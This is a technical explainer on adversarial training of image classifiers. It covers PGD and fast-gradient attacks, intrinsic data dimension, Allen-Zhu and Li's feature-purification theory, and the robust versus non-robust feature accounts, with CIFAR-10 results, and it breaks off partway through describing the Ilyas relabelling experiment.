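# How adversarial training shapes learned features, and how the dimension of data affects robustness

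## Adversarial training, features and the dimension of data

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning model, usually a neural network that classifies images, so that small malicious changes to an input do not change the answer. Someone who knows an ordinary network can add a pattern to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network misclassify it, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Adversarial training fits the network to altered copies of the training photographs, rather than to the originals as standard training does. The training program makes new copies at every step, altering them to raise the network's current loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are.

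Adversarial training makes networks only partly robust, and it lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. The best adversarially trained network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) correctly classified 46% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that comparison correctly classifies 75.28% of images under a tougher set of attacks of the same size. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model.

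Researchers are less sure why adversarial training works and why standard training leaves networks so fragile. Most mathematical explanations start either from a network's features, which are the patterns it learns to detect, or from the geometry of the data. An image, for example, has thousands of pixel values but varies in far fewer ways.

### Measuring robustness

A network receives an image as a list x of D numbers, one for each pixel value. A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, which the attacker adds to x. Two measures of its size are common. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the ℓ₂ norm is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4. The perturbation radius ε is the largest size the attacker may use.

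The choice of norm matters a great deal when D is large, because an ℓ∞ attacker may change every coordinate by ε at once. A common ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Each image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing all of them by this amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of about 1.74. The usual ℓ₂ radius on the same images is only 0.5.

Standard error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network gets wrong. Robust error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the radius causes a wrong prediction. Robust error is at least as high as standard error, because leaving the input unchanged counts as a perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation on a large network, so researchers usually run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs for which at least one succeeds. This gives a lower bound on robust error, since a better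 attack can find more such inputs.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, the aim is to

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label of x. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst allowed perturbation of this input for this network. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: find weights for which even the worst perturbation does little harm.

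The attack on the inner problem that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack.

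Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Against an ℓ∞ limit it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed radius of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move each pixel by a small step in the direction of its sign.
3. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

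The trainer then updates the weights as usual, using the final point in place of the original image. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and 7 steps of size 2. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) points out that adversarial training can therefore take about ten times as much computation as standard training.

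PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experimental evidence. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, though an isolated worse point could still exist. The outer step also lacks a guarantee. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the worst-case loss, but it assumes a smoothness that common networks lack and an exact maximum that PGD may not find. In practice, the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

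Networks trained on the one-step attack with large ε overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to PGD. A standard MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack, while the PGD-trained network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack tested.

### Many tiny weights

A linear classifier shows where much of the trouble comes from, and here the algebra is exact. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, with one weight per pixel, and predicts a class from the score's sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If the attacker may move each pixel by at most ε, the best choice is to move each one by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then moves by

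ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ₁ norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

An MNIST digit has D = 784 pixels. Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1. One linear classifier has a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and another has 784 weights of 1/28 each, about 0.036, so both weight vectors have ℓ₂ length 1. The attacker can shift the first classifier's score by up to 0.1 and the second's by up to 0.1 × 784/28 = 2.8. Each pixel contributes less than 0.004 to the second shift, but all 784 contributions have the same sign. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is again 0.1. An ℓ₂ attacker with radius 0.1 can also shift either classifier's score by at most 0.1.

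High dimension alone does not make the spread-out classifier vulnerable. Suppose the real difference between the classes is also spread over all the pixels and shifts each one by an amount a in the helpful direction. This signal contributes a‖w‖₁ to the score, and the attack overturns it only if ε is larger than a. The classifier becomes vulnerable when it relies on many coordinates that each carry less signal than the attacker may add.

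Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under the sign attack at ε = 0.25. For a linear classifier with weights w, this attack reduces the margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct class, by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore has a closed form, in which the trainer subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin before computing the loss. This penalises large numbers of small weights and shifts the solution towards pixels that help classification enough to outweigh the penalty. So even in a linear model, adversarial training changes which parts of the input the classifier uses.

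It is debatable how far this explanation applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough around each input for it to hold, and the success of the one-step attack supports their argument. But many modern networks are only piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The sum of many small contributions, which explains the vulnerability of linear models well, is therefore at best a partial explanation for deep networks.

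### Features that move and features that stay put

The word "feature" has two uses in this literature. It can mean a pattern in the input that helps predict the label, such as an ear or a texture. It can also mean the hidden weight vector that detects such a pattern. Most of the theory concerns two-layer networks, which compute

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_mφ(w_m·x + b_m)

Here each wⱼ is a hidden weight vector with D entries, and φ is usually the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden unit responds when the input points along its wⱼ. The weights start out random, so they detect no particular pattern. Feature learning is training in which the weights move far from their initial values and align with useful patterns.

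Training can also succeed when the weights barely move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied networks in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. They multiplied the output of a layer with m units by 1/√m. Each weight vector then needs to move only by an amount on the order of 1/√m, or roughly a thousandth for a million units, because m such movements, each multiplied by 1/√m, add up to a change of order 1 in the output.

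When the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀ describes the network well:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(θ₀, x)

The gradient ∇f(θ₀, x) is a long list of numbers that depends on the input x and the random initial parameters θ₀. These numbers act as fixed features, and training only adjusts the weight on each. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of their gradients. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit this kernel stays constant throughout training.

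Researchers also call this regime lazy training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) traces it to how the model is scaled, and shows a two-layer ReLU network becoming lazy when its initial weights are large. A network can be very wide without being lazy. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) says the linear theory explains why oversized networks are easy to train and can still generalise, but that other infinite-width limits are not lazy and can do better.

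While the linear approximation holds, adversarial training can only reweight a fixed list of features. Any claim that it changes the features themselves needs a theory in which the hidden weights change substantially. There is evidence that they do. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the weights of an adversarially trained MNIST network and found them markedly more localised and easier to interpret than those of its standard counterpart.

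### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

The ambient dimension of a dataset is the number of input coordinates. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. One well-known dataset has 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) change between pictures, so the intrinsic dimension is 3 and the gap between the two dimensions is 4,093. Such data lie on a curved surface called a manifold. An on-manifold perturbation moves a picture along this surface, as a slight turn of the camera would. An off-manifold perturbation moves it perpendicular to the surface, to a picture that no camera position or lighting would produce.

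The intrinsic dimension of ordinary photographs is unknown, so researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring data points. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) describe the usual methods in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Local principal component analysis (PCA) counts the directions in which a point and its neighbours spread appreciably, typically those with more than 5% of the largest variance. The maximum-likelihood estimator uses how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, since in d dimensions doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number of points inside by about 2 to the power d. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator uses only the ratio of each point's second-nearest distance to its nearest, which tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions.

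Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, applied all three to the two standard image sets:

| Dataset | Coordinates | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.36 | 14.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.66 | 31.65 |

The estimators disagree on which dataset is more complex. Local PCA gives the digits a much higher dimension than the photographs, while the other two reverse the order. For images of the digit 1 alone, the eight methods in the survey by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux gave estimates from 7.9 to 84.7. Estimates from a single method also depend on its settings. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used maximum likelihood throughout *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, and their CIFAR-10 estimate rose from 13 to 26 as they raised the number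 of neighbours from 3 to 20.

Some sources of error in estimates of dimension are known. Noise inflates every estimate, especially in small neighbourhoods, while the curvature of the surface distorts estimates from large ones. When there are thousands of coordinates, PCA methods can also mistake an accumulation of tiny variances for real directions. Methods based on neighbour distances instead underestimate the dimension. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) tested them on spheres of known dimension between 10 and 40. Both the two-nearest-neighbour and maximum-likelihood estimates were too low, and the gap grew with the dimension. Their own estimator gives higher values on MNIST digits. It is somewhat reassuring that when Pope and colleagues generated artificial photographs with only 10 adjustable inputs, they got maximum-likelihood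 estimates close to 10.

The differences between these estimates matter little to an argument that needs only a large gap between the intrinsic dimension and the input dimension. By every estimate in the table, more than 740 of MNIST's 784 dimensions and more than 3,000 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 are surplus. The differences matter much more in a formula that grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension d, because 2 to the power d increases by a factor of over 30 million between d = 13 and d = 38.

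### Two networks that fit the same data

The usual perturbation radius is much smaller than the typical distance between images of different classes, which leaves room for a decision boundary that is robust for both. The fragility of classifiers therefore can't be explained by saying that robust ones don't exist. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with enough hidden units can represent such a boundary. The network may need to be large, since small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although standard training worked on them.

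A toy case shows that a classifier can fit the data perfectly without being robust. Let each data point have two coordinates. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. The score x₁ + c·x₂ classifies every point correctly, with the same standard loss, for any value of c. With c = 0, an attacker must move a point by an ℓ₂ distance of 1 to change its class. With c = 10, a distance of 0.1 is enough, almost all of it along the coordinate in which the data never vary. Under standard training, the value of c therefore depends on the training algorithm and where it starts. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency to reach one solution among many that fit the data an implicit bias. Adversarial training at radius ε favors c = 0, because that value maximizes the worst-case margin, 1 − ε√(1 + c²).

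The same problem arises in deep networks, which have millions of weights instead of one c. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) ask why standard training tends to find fragile solutions when robust ones also fit the data, and how adversarial training leads to the robust ones. They answer that standard training mostly learns non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that the allowed perturbation can erase or reverse, and that adversarial training shifts learning towards patterns that survive it. Haldar and colleagues give a geometric explanation. They prove for two-layer networks that the perturbation needed to fool a standard-trained network shrinks as the dimension gap grows.

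## Removing small dense components from learned weights

In the toy case, the fragile classifier put weight on a coordinate in which the data never vary. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that gradient descent can produce a similar flaw in a two-layer network that learns its features from random initialization. In their model, standard training typically makes each hidden weight vector the sum of one useful pattern and a small mixture of all the others. Natural inputs barely activate the mixture, but an attacker can perturb an input so that it does. Adversarial training makes the network robust by removing the mixture.

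They named this feature purification. They argue that adversarial training cleans a small part of each feature (here, each hidden weight vector) that standard training has already found, without learning new robust features or discarding old non-robust ones. But *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that in toy networks that store more features than they have dimensions (known as superposition), adversarial training drops more features than standard training does.

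### Inputs built from a few patterns

Allen-Zhu and Li generate each input as

x = Mz + ξ

The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M are a dictionary of d perpendicular patterns, each of length 1. The list z gives the strength of each pattern, and ξ is noise. Here d is also the number of input coordinates (D above). The entries of z are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. In any one input, most entries are zero and about k are nonzero, with sizes between 1/√k and 1. The whole signal has a length of about 1. Researchers have long used this sparse coding model for images, text and speech.

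The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths:

y = sign(w*·z) = sign(w*₁z₁ + … + w*_d z_d)

All the weights w*ⱼ have a similar size, so no single pattern dominates.

The main theorems use k = d^0.36 as their standard case. With d = 10,000, about 27 patterns appear in each input, typically with a strength of about 1/√27 ≈ 0.19. The noise may be longer than the signal, but noise of length 1 spread over 10,000 directions adds only about 0.01 to each. These numbers illustrate how the quantities scale and don't predict what a particular network would do, because the theorems hold only for sufficiently large d and leave their constants unspecified.

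The obvious classifier measures the strength of every pattern and sums the results, weighted by w*ⱼ. It is linear in x, so it has the problem of many tiny weights. Scores on unperturbed inputs are around 1 in size, while a perturbation of length s along Mw* changes the score by about s√d = 100s, so a length of around 0.01 flips most labels. No linear classifier can withstand perturbations of about this size. If the noise is large enough, a linear classifier isn't accurate even on unperturbed inputs.

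A classifier with a threshold does much better. It ignores every pattern whose measured strength is below 1/(2√k), about 0.1 in the example, and adds up the rest. The attacker can no longer add up thousands of tiny changes to inactive patterns, because each one must change by about 0.1 before it affects the score. The attacker can still change the 27 or so active patterns, but a perturbation of length s can change the score through them by only about s√27 ≈ 5s. This classifier withstands perturbations up to a small fraction of 1/√k, and no classifier can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

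A pair of ReLU units can apply the threshold, since ReLU(u − b) − ReLU(−u − b) is zero whenever u lies between −b and b. So a robust two-layer network exists for these data, with the patterns M₁, …, M_d as its hidden weights and a threshold b of about 1/(2√k). Standard training gets close to this network but does not reach it.

### Aligning with one pattern each

The network that Allen-Zhu and Li analysed has slightly more than d hidden units. Each unit i contributes

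ReLU(wᵢ·x − b) − ReLU(−wᵢ·x − b)

to the output. A little random noise inside each ReLU smooths the function and simplifies the proof. Gradient descent trains only the hidden weights wᵢ, using the logistic loss with a form of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. It does not train the threshold b. The authors raise b by hand, by a fixed amount per step, from a level that suits the tiny starting weights to just under 1/√k.

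At the start, a unit's alignments wᵢ·M₁, …, wᵢ·M_d with the patterns are independent draws from a normal distribution. The largest of d draws is typically about √(2 log d) standard deviations from zero, or 4.3 for d = 10,000. The threshold starts near this level, and a small share of units slightly exceed it for exactly one pattern.

Suppose unit i has such an alignment with pattern j. When pattern j appears at full strength, the unit turns on and gradient descent strengthens the alignment. The average gain per step is of order 1/d times the learning rate. The sign of any other pattern's strength hardly affects whether the unit turns on, so that pattern's positive and negative updates nearly cancel. The rising threshold keeps these slower-growing alignments from catching up. The small initial advantage therefore grows until the unit points mostly along pattern j.

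Allen-Zhu and Li call this winning a lottery ticket, and they prove that every pattern gets at least one winning unit. The network's accuracy is still about 50% at this stage because the weights are too small to produce a useful output. But the set of inputs that activate each unit already has little relation to the original set, so the neural tangent kernel no longer describes the network.

### Why the gradient keeps adding the mixture

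The loss now starts to fall, and the second component appears. For unit i, the direction of steepest descent is approximately

the average over inputs of [ y · ℓ′ · 1(unit i is on) · Mz ]

Here ℓ′ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for inputs the network classifies badly, and 1(unit i is on) is 1 if either ReLU of the unit is on and 0 otherwise. Consider how fast the weights grow along the dense direction Mw* = w*₁M₁ + … + w*_dM_d. Because the patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, Mz·Mw* equals z·w*. The push along Mw* is therefore

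the average of [ ℓ′ · 1(unit i is on) · y(w*·z) ] = the average of [ ℓ′ · 1(unit i is on) · |w*·z| ]

The two sides are equal because y is the sign of w*·z. None of the factors on the right can be negative, so at every step, every input that activates the unit pushes its weights towards Mw*.

A rough balance gives the size of the result. A winning unit is on for a share of about k/d of the inputs, those that contain its pattern, so the push is of order k/d. Weight decay shrinks the component in proportion to its size, at a rate of about 1/d. The two cancel when wᵢ·Mw* is about k, which amounts to a coefficient of about k/d for each of the d patterns. Apart from constants and an overall scale, the trained unit is

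wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) × (the sum of w*ⱼ′Mⱼ′ over all the other patterns j′)

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a dense mixture. In Theorem 5.2, they prove that each unit has at most a constant number of large components, and that a number of units proportional to d have exactly one. They also prove that the average coefficient of the remaining patterns is k/d, to within a very small power of d.

Gradient descent adds the mixture because the direction Mw* correlates with the label at each step. It adds any such direction, whether or not the finished network benefits, and Mw* may even be useless as a classifier when the noise is large. Overlap between the patterns can't explain the mixture, because the patterns are perpendicular. Overfitting can't explain it either, since it appears even with unlimited data. Further standard training adds the mixture even when the units start exactly at M₁, …,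 M_d.

### How a short perturbation exploits it

In the example, each coefficient in the mixture is about 27/10,000 = 0.0027. For a natural input of length 1, w*·z is around 1 in size, so the mixture changes wᵢ·x by about 0.0027. Removing the mixture would therefore barely improve the standard training loss. A perturbation of length 1 along Mw* changes wᵢ·x by (k/d)√d ≈ 0.27, which is √d = 100 times the mixture's effect on a natural input of the same length.

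Sparsity alone accounts for a good part of this factor. Even if the signs of the 27 active patterns always lined up with w*, w*·z would be about √27 ≈ 5 on natural inputs, and the perturbation would still have about 19 times their effect. The rest of the factor arises because the signs are independent, so the patterns' contributions mostly cancel.

A shift of 0.27s in one unit is small when the perturbation's length s is small. But about k units are on at once, and the perturbation pushes all of their outputs towards the wrong label. The total shift is about

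k × (k/√d) × s = k²s/√d ≈ 7s

The useful parts of the same units add only about 0.27s. The output is of order 1, so a perturbation of length √d/k² ≈ 0.14 can reverse it.

The 27 patterns active in the input account for only 0.27% of this perturbation's squared length, so nearly all of it lies along patterns absent from the input. Without noise, a small natural change can only alter the strengths of patterns already present. The attack is therefore almost entirely off-manifold, as in the toy case, even though the data as a whole use all d directions.

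### Guarantees before and after adversarial training

Theorem 5.1 makes the failure of standard training exact. With polynomially many examples, the standard error tends to zero as d grows. Yet at any ℓ₂ radius τ of at least 1/k^(0.5+10c), where c is a small positive constant, the perturbation

δ = −τ y Mw*/‖Mw*‖₂

fools the network on almost every input. The result holds even if training continues for more than polynomially many steps.

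This perturbation depends on the label and the data distribution but not on the network's random initialization. Every network trained this way on these data develops a mixture in the same direction, so an attack on one also works on the others. Allen-Zhu and Li propose that this is why real attacks often transfer between independently trained networks. Transfer is extreme in their model because one fixed perturbation per class defeats nearly every input, whereas attackers usually compute a new perturbation for each photograph. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test transfer in their image experiments.

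Theorem 5.3 covers adversarial training that starts from the standard-trained network and uses an ℓ₂ radius τ of at most 1/k^(0.5+c). After about k^(2+c)/η more steps, where η is the learning rate, the error under the training attack tends to zero. If that attack is the one-step fast gradient method, which for ℓ₂ moves the input by τ along the gradient, the network is robust to every perturbation within the radius. The weights hardly change during this training, as the sum of their squared changes is a vanishing fraction of the sum of their squares.

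The proof compares the network with a hypothetical one that keeps only the large components of each weight vector. This comparison network does nearly as well on attacked inputs as the standard-trained network does on natural ones. It is also close to the standard-trained network, because the dense mixture removed from each weight vector has a length of only about k/√d. The loss is convex in the weights if the set of active units for each input is held fixed. A standard argument then shows that gradient descent does about as well on average as the comparison network and stays close to it.

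One-step attacks suffice because such short perturbations switch few units on or off. The output is therefore almost linear in δ, and one step is the best attack on a linear function. Image networks are not always this close to linear, as the failure of training on large one-step attacks shows.

The theorem implies that the network stops responding to the mixture if the training attack is good. A weak attack may leave part of the mixture in place. The theorem also doesn't prove that the weights become exactly M₁, …, M_d.

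The proven advantage of adversarial training is narrow. Ignoring constants and very small powers of d, standard training fails at a radius of √d/k², where k is the number of active patterns, and adversarial training succeeds up to 1/√k. The first radius is smaller only if k is above d^(1/3), and the proof for adversarial training needs k below about d^0.4. For d = 10,000, k must be between 22 and 40. At k = 27, the radii are about 0.14 and 0.19, which differ by a factor of only 1.4, and this factor grows as d^0.04. Under extra conditions on the dictionary, a parallel result holds for ℓ∞ attacks, with standard training failing at about 1/k² and adversarial training succeeding up to about 1/k^1.75.

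### Why fixed features and simple polynomials fail

Allen-Zhu and Li also proved a limit on how robust a classifier can be if it only reweights fixed features. Theorem 5.6 uses the easiest version of the data, in which there is no noise and each pattern is a single coordinate, so a linear classifier is perfectly accurate. The theorem covers every classifier that the neural tangent kernel of their network can express with polynomially many units. If k is a suitably small power of d, all of these classifiers have a robust error of at least about one half at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/k^100, whereas an adversarially trained ReLU network is robust at a radius of about 1/k^1.76. The same bound applies to polynomials of constant degree, because the kernel can represent them.

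Intuitively, these simple functions can't filter out weak signals while responding to strong ones, as a threshold can. The proof uses pairs of opposite inputs, z and −z, which always have opposite labels. After some smoothing, a kernel classifier is close to a polynomial of constant degree. The attacker can find a small dense perturbation δ at which this polynomial is far from zero. Adding a sparse natural input to δ changes the polynomial's value only slightly, so for almost all pairs the classifier assigns the same label to z + δ and −z + δ, and one of those labels must be wrong.

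The paper proves that adversarial training makes a fragile network robust and that kernels can't match this robustness, but not for the same values of k. The proof that standard training fails needs k above d^(1/3), but k must be a tiny power of d for the kernel to provably fail at a radius that the adversarially trained network provably withstands.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) similarly shows that very wide networks trained in the lazy regime, where weights barely move, remain vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step, even when theory guarantees that they generalise well.

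### Measurements on CIFAR-10

The theorems cover only two-layer networks, so Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effects in AlexNet and ResNet-34, two well-known deep image networks. They first checked whether the starting point of adversarial training matters. In these results for ResNet-34, the first figure is robust accuracy and the figure in brackets is accuracy on unaltered images:

| Training | ℓ∞ attack, radius 8/255 | ℓ₂ attack, radius 1 |
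|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 45.7% (71.6%) | 42.3% (64.3%) |
| Adversarial, from standard-trained weights | 46.0% (73.7%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

They then measured how far the weights move, one layer at a time. They trained ResNet-34 adversarially for 50 passes over the data, froze the layers below the chosen one, and reset the rest to random values. They then trained the reset layers for 50 passes with standard training and up to 50 more with adversarial training. After the standard stage, the network classified more than 80% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%, even though its lower layers came from a robust network. After the adversarial stage, robust accuracy was above 42% and standard accuracy above 65%.

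They compared weight vectors using the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. Purification predicts a low value, such as 0.2 or less, between a unit's random starting weights and its trained weights, and a high value, such as 0.8 or more, between its weights before and after the adversarial stage. They report that most units in both networks fit this pattern. In the worked example, removing the whole mixture would give a cosine of about 0.96.

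The similarity is partly due to when they stopped training. They ended the adversarial stage as soon as accuracy matched that of the original robust network, because with weight decay, longer training can move individual units a long way and even make two units swap places.

In a different experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the removed component is dense. They rebuilt 100 images as combinations of a network's learned weight vectors, using as few vectors as possible. Adversarially trained vectors gave sparser reconstructions than standard-trained ones. For AlexNet's first layer, the reconstructions they show use about 4% of the vectors on average. They also rebuilt adversarial perturbations from the adversarially trained vectors. Those aimed at standard-trained networks needed more vectors than those aimed at adversarially trained ones, as the theory predicts.

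These results are consistent with purification, but they don't show that dense mixtures make deep networks fragile. A direct test would subtract the dense part from the weights of a standard-trained network and check whether the network becomes robust. The paper doesn't include this test.

The theory also does not fully explain the accuracy figures. In the theoretical model, adversarial training brings the error on both natural and attacked inputs close to zero, but the real ResNet-34 lost at least 20 percentage points of standard accuracy and still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Adversarial training must therefore have effects on the real network that the theory does not cover.

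### How much depends on the assumptions

The robust classifier needs clean patterns and a threshold near the strength of the signal. Allen-Zhu and Li set the threshold by hand, on a schedule, instead of training it. They defend the schedule as realistic because the units of a large network trained on CIFAR-10 also become active on fewer inputs as training goes on. They also say the analysis extends to trained thresholds when the noise in single directions is strong enough, but they omit the proof. The schedule doesn't bias the result against standard training, because the mixture builds up even with a well-chosen threshold. But it does leave adversarial training with an easier task, which is to remove only the mixture.

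Starting from a standard-trained network lets the proof compare the same unit before and after adversarial training. In practice, adversarial training usually starts from random weights, and Allen-Zhu and Li expect that it then avoids learning the mixtures in the first place. Their ResNet-34 results suggest that the starting point matters little when standard and adversarial training use the same images and labels.

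Raising the perturbation radius gradually can matter a great deal when a network was first trained on a different task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adapted six standard-trained networks to five new image datasets. Adversarial training at a fixed ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 often gave poor results. A Swin transformer, for example, reached only 7.7% standard accuracy on a dataset of similar-looking aircraft. When the radius started at zero and increased gradually, its standard accuracy reached 73.8%, and its robust accuracy rose from 4.8% to 32.0%. On Caltech, an easier dataset of varied objects, the gradual schedule raised the same network's standard accuracy from 80.0% to 85.4% but left its robust accuracy almost unchanged.

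These failures are consistent with Theorem 5.3, which covers a network that has already learned the patterns for its task before the attacks begin. Ngnawé and colleagues found that a fixed radius delays this learning, and on the aircraft images the delay lasted until after the 30th pass over the data. With their remedy, the network first learns the task and then becomes robust, as in the theorem. Allen-Zhu and Li also raised the radius gradually from zero over the first ten passes in their ℓ₂ experiments.

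The most doubtful assumption is that patterns occur independently, since in photographs edges continue into other edges and textures fill whole regions. Allen-Zhu and Li accept that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity, so the non-robust part of a real feature may be more than a dense mixture. They also point out that the outcome depends on the data, since standard training alone reaches the best possible robust accuracy on some simple distributions made of Gaussian clusters. Li and Li's later analysis models each image instead as a set of patches that carry robust or non-robust features.

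## Shifting learning from non-robust to robust features

In the purification account, the fragile part of each hidden weight vector is a by-product of gradient descent that barely helps accuracy. Other researchers argue that fragile features do help, because images contain many faint patterns that predict the label. In their view, standard training uses these patterns because they improve accuracy, even though an attacker can reverse them. Adversarial training then has to move the network to patterns that are harder to reverse.

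### One strong signal and thousands of weak ones

The idea goes back to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which builds it into a simple data model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input coordinate equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates follows a normal distribution with mean a·y and variance 1, where a is small.

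With d = 10,000 and a = 0.03, the sign of one weak coordinate matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak coordinate from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the sign of the average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attack hardly affects the first coordinate, which is always 1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues called the first coordinate a robust feature and the others non-robust features.

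No classifier can be both very accurate and robust on these data. After the attack, an input whose first coordinate matches its label looks exactly like a natural input from the other class whose first coordinate doesn't match. Such natural inputs make up 5% of the other class. A classifier that is 99% accurate on natural inputs can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it must misclassify at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. In general, robust accuracy on these data is at most 19 times the error rate on natural inputs.

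Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training method determines which side of this trade-off a linear classifier falls on. When the weak coordinates are slightly stronger (a of at least 0.04 in the example), standard training gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives a classifier that is 95% accurate with or without an attack, for any ε below 1. They saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST, where the standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

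This trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be avoidable on real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in standard test sets and concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. That makes the impossibility result less applicable to real images, but it does not undermine the distinction between robust and non-robust features. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that a network may rely on non-robust features even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

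### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the distinction into a general definition. A feature here is any function f that takes an input and returns a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if

the average of y·f(x) is above zero

and robustly useful if

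the average of [ the minimum over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] is still above zero.

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on unmodified inputs, but small adversarial perturbations can break that correlation. Standard training does not discourage models from using such features, because they lower the standard loss as well as any others.

To show that real datasets contain them, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all appear to have the wrong label:

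1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by moving to the next class in the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer".
3. Perturb the image towards the target class with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5.
4. Give the perturbed image the target label.
5. Train a new network on these images with standard training, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

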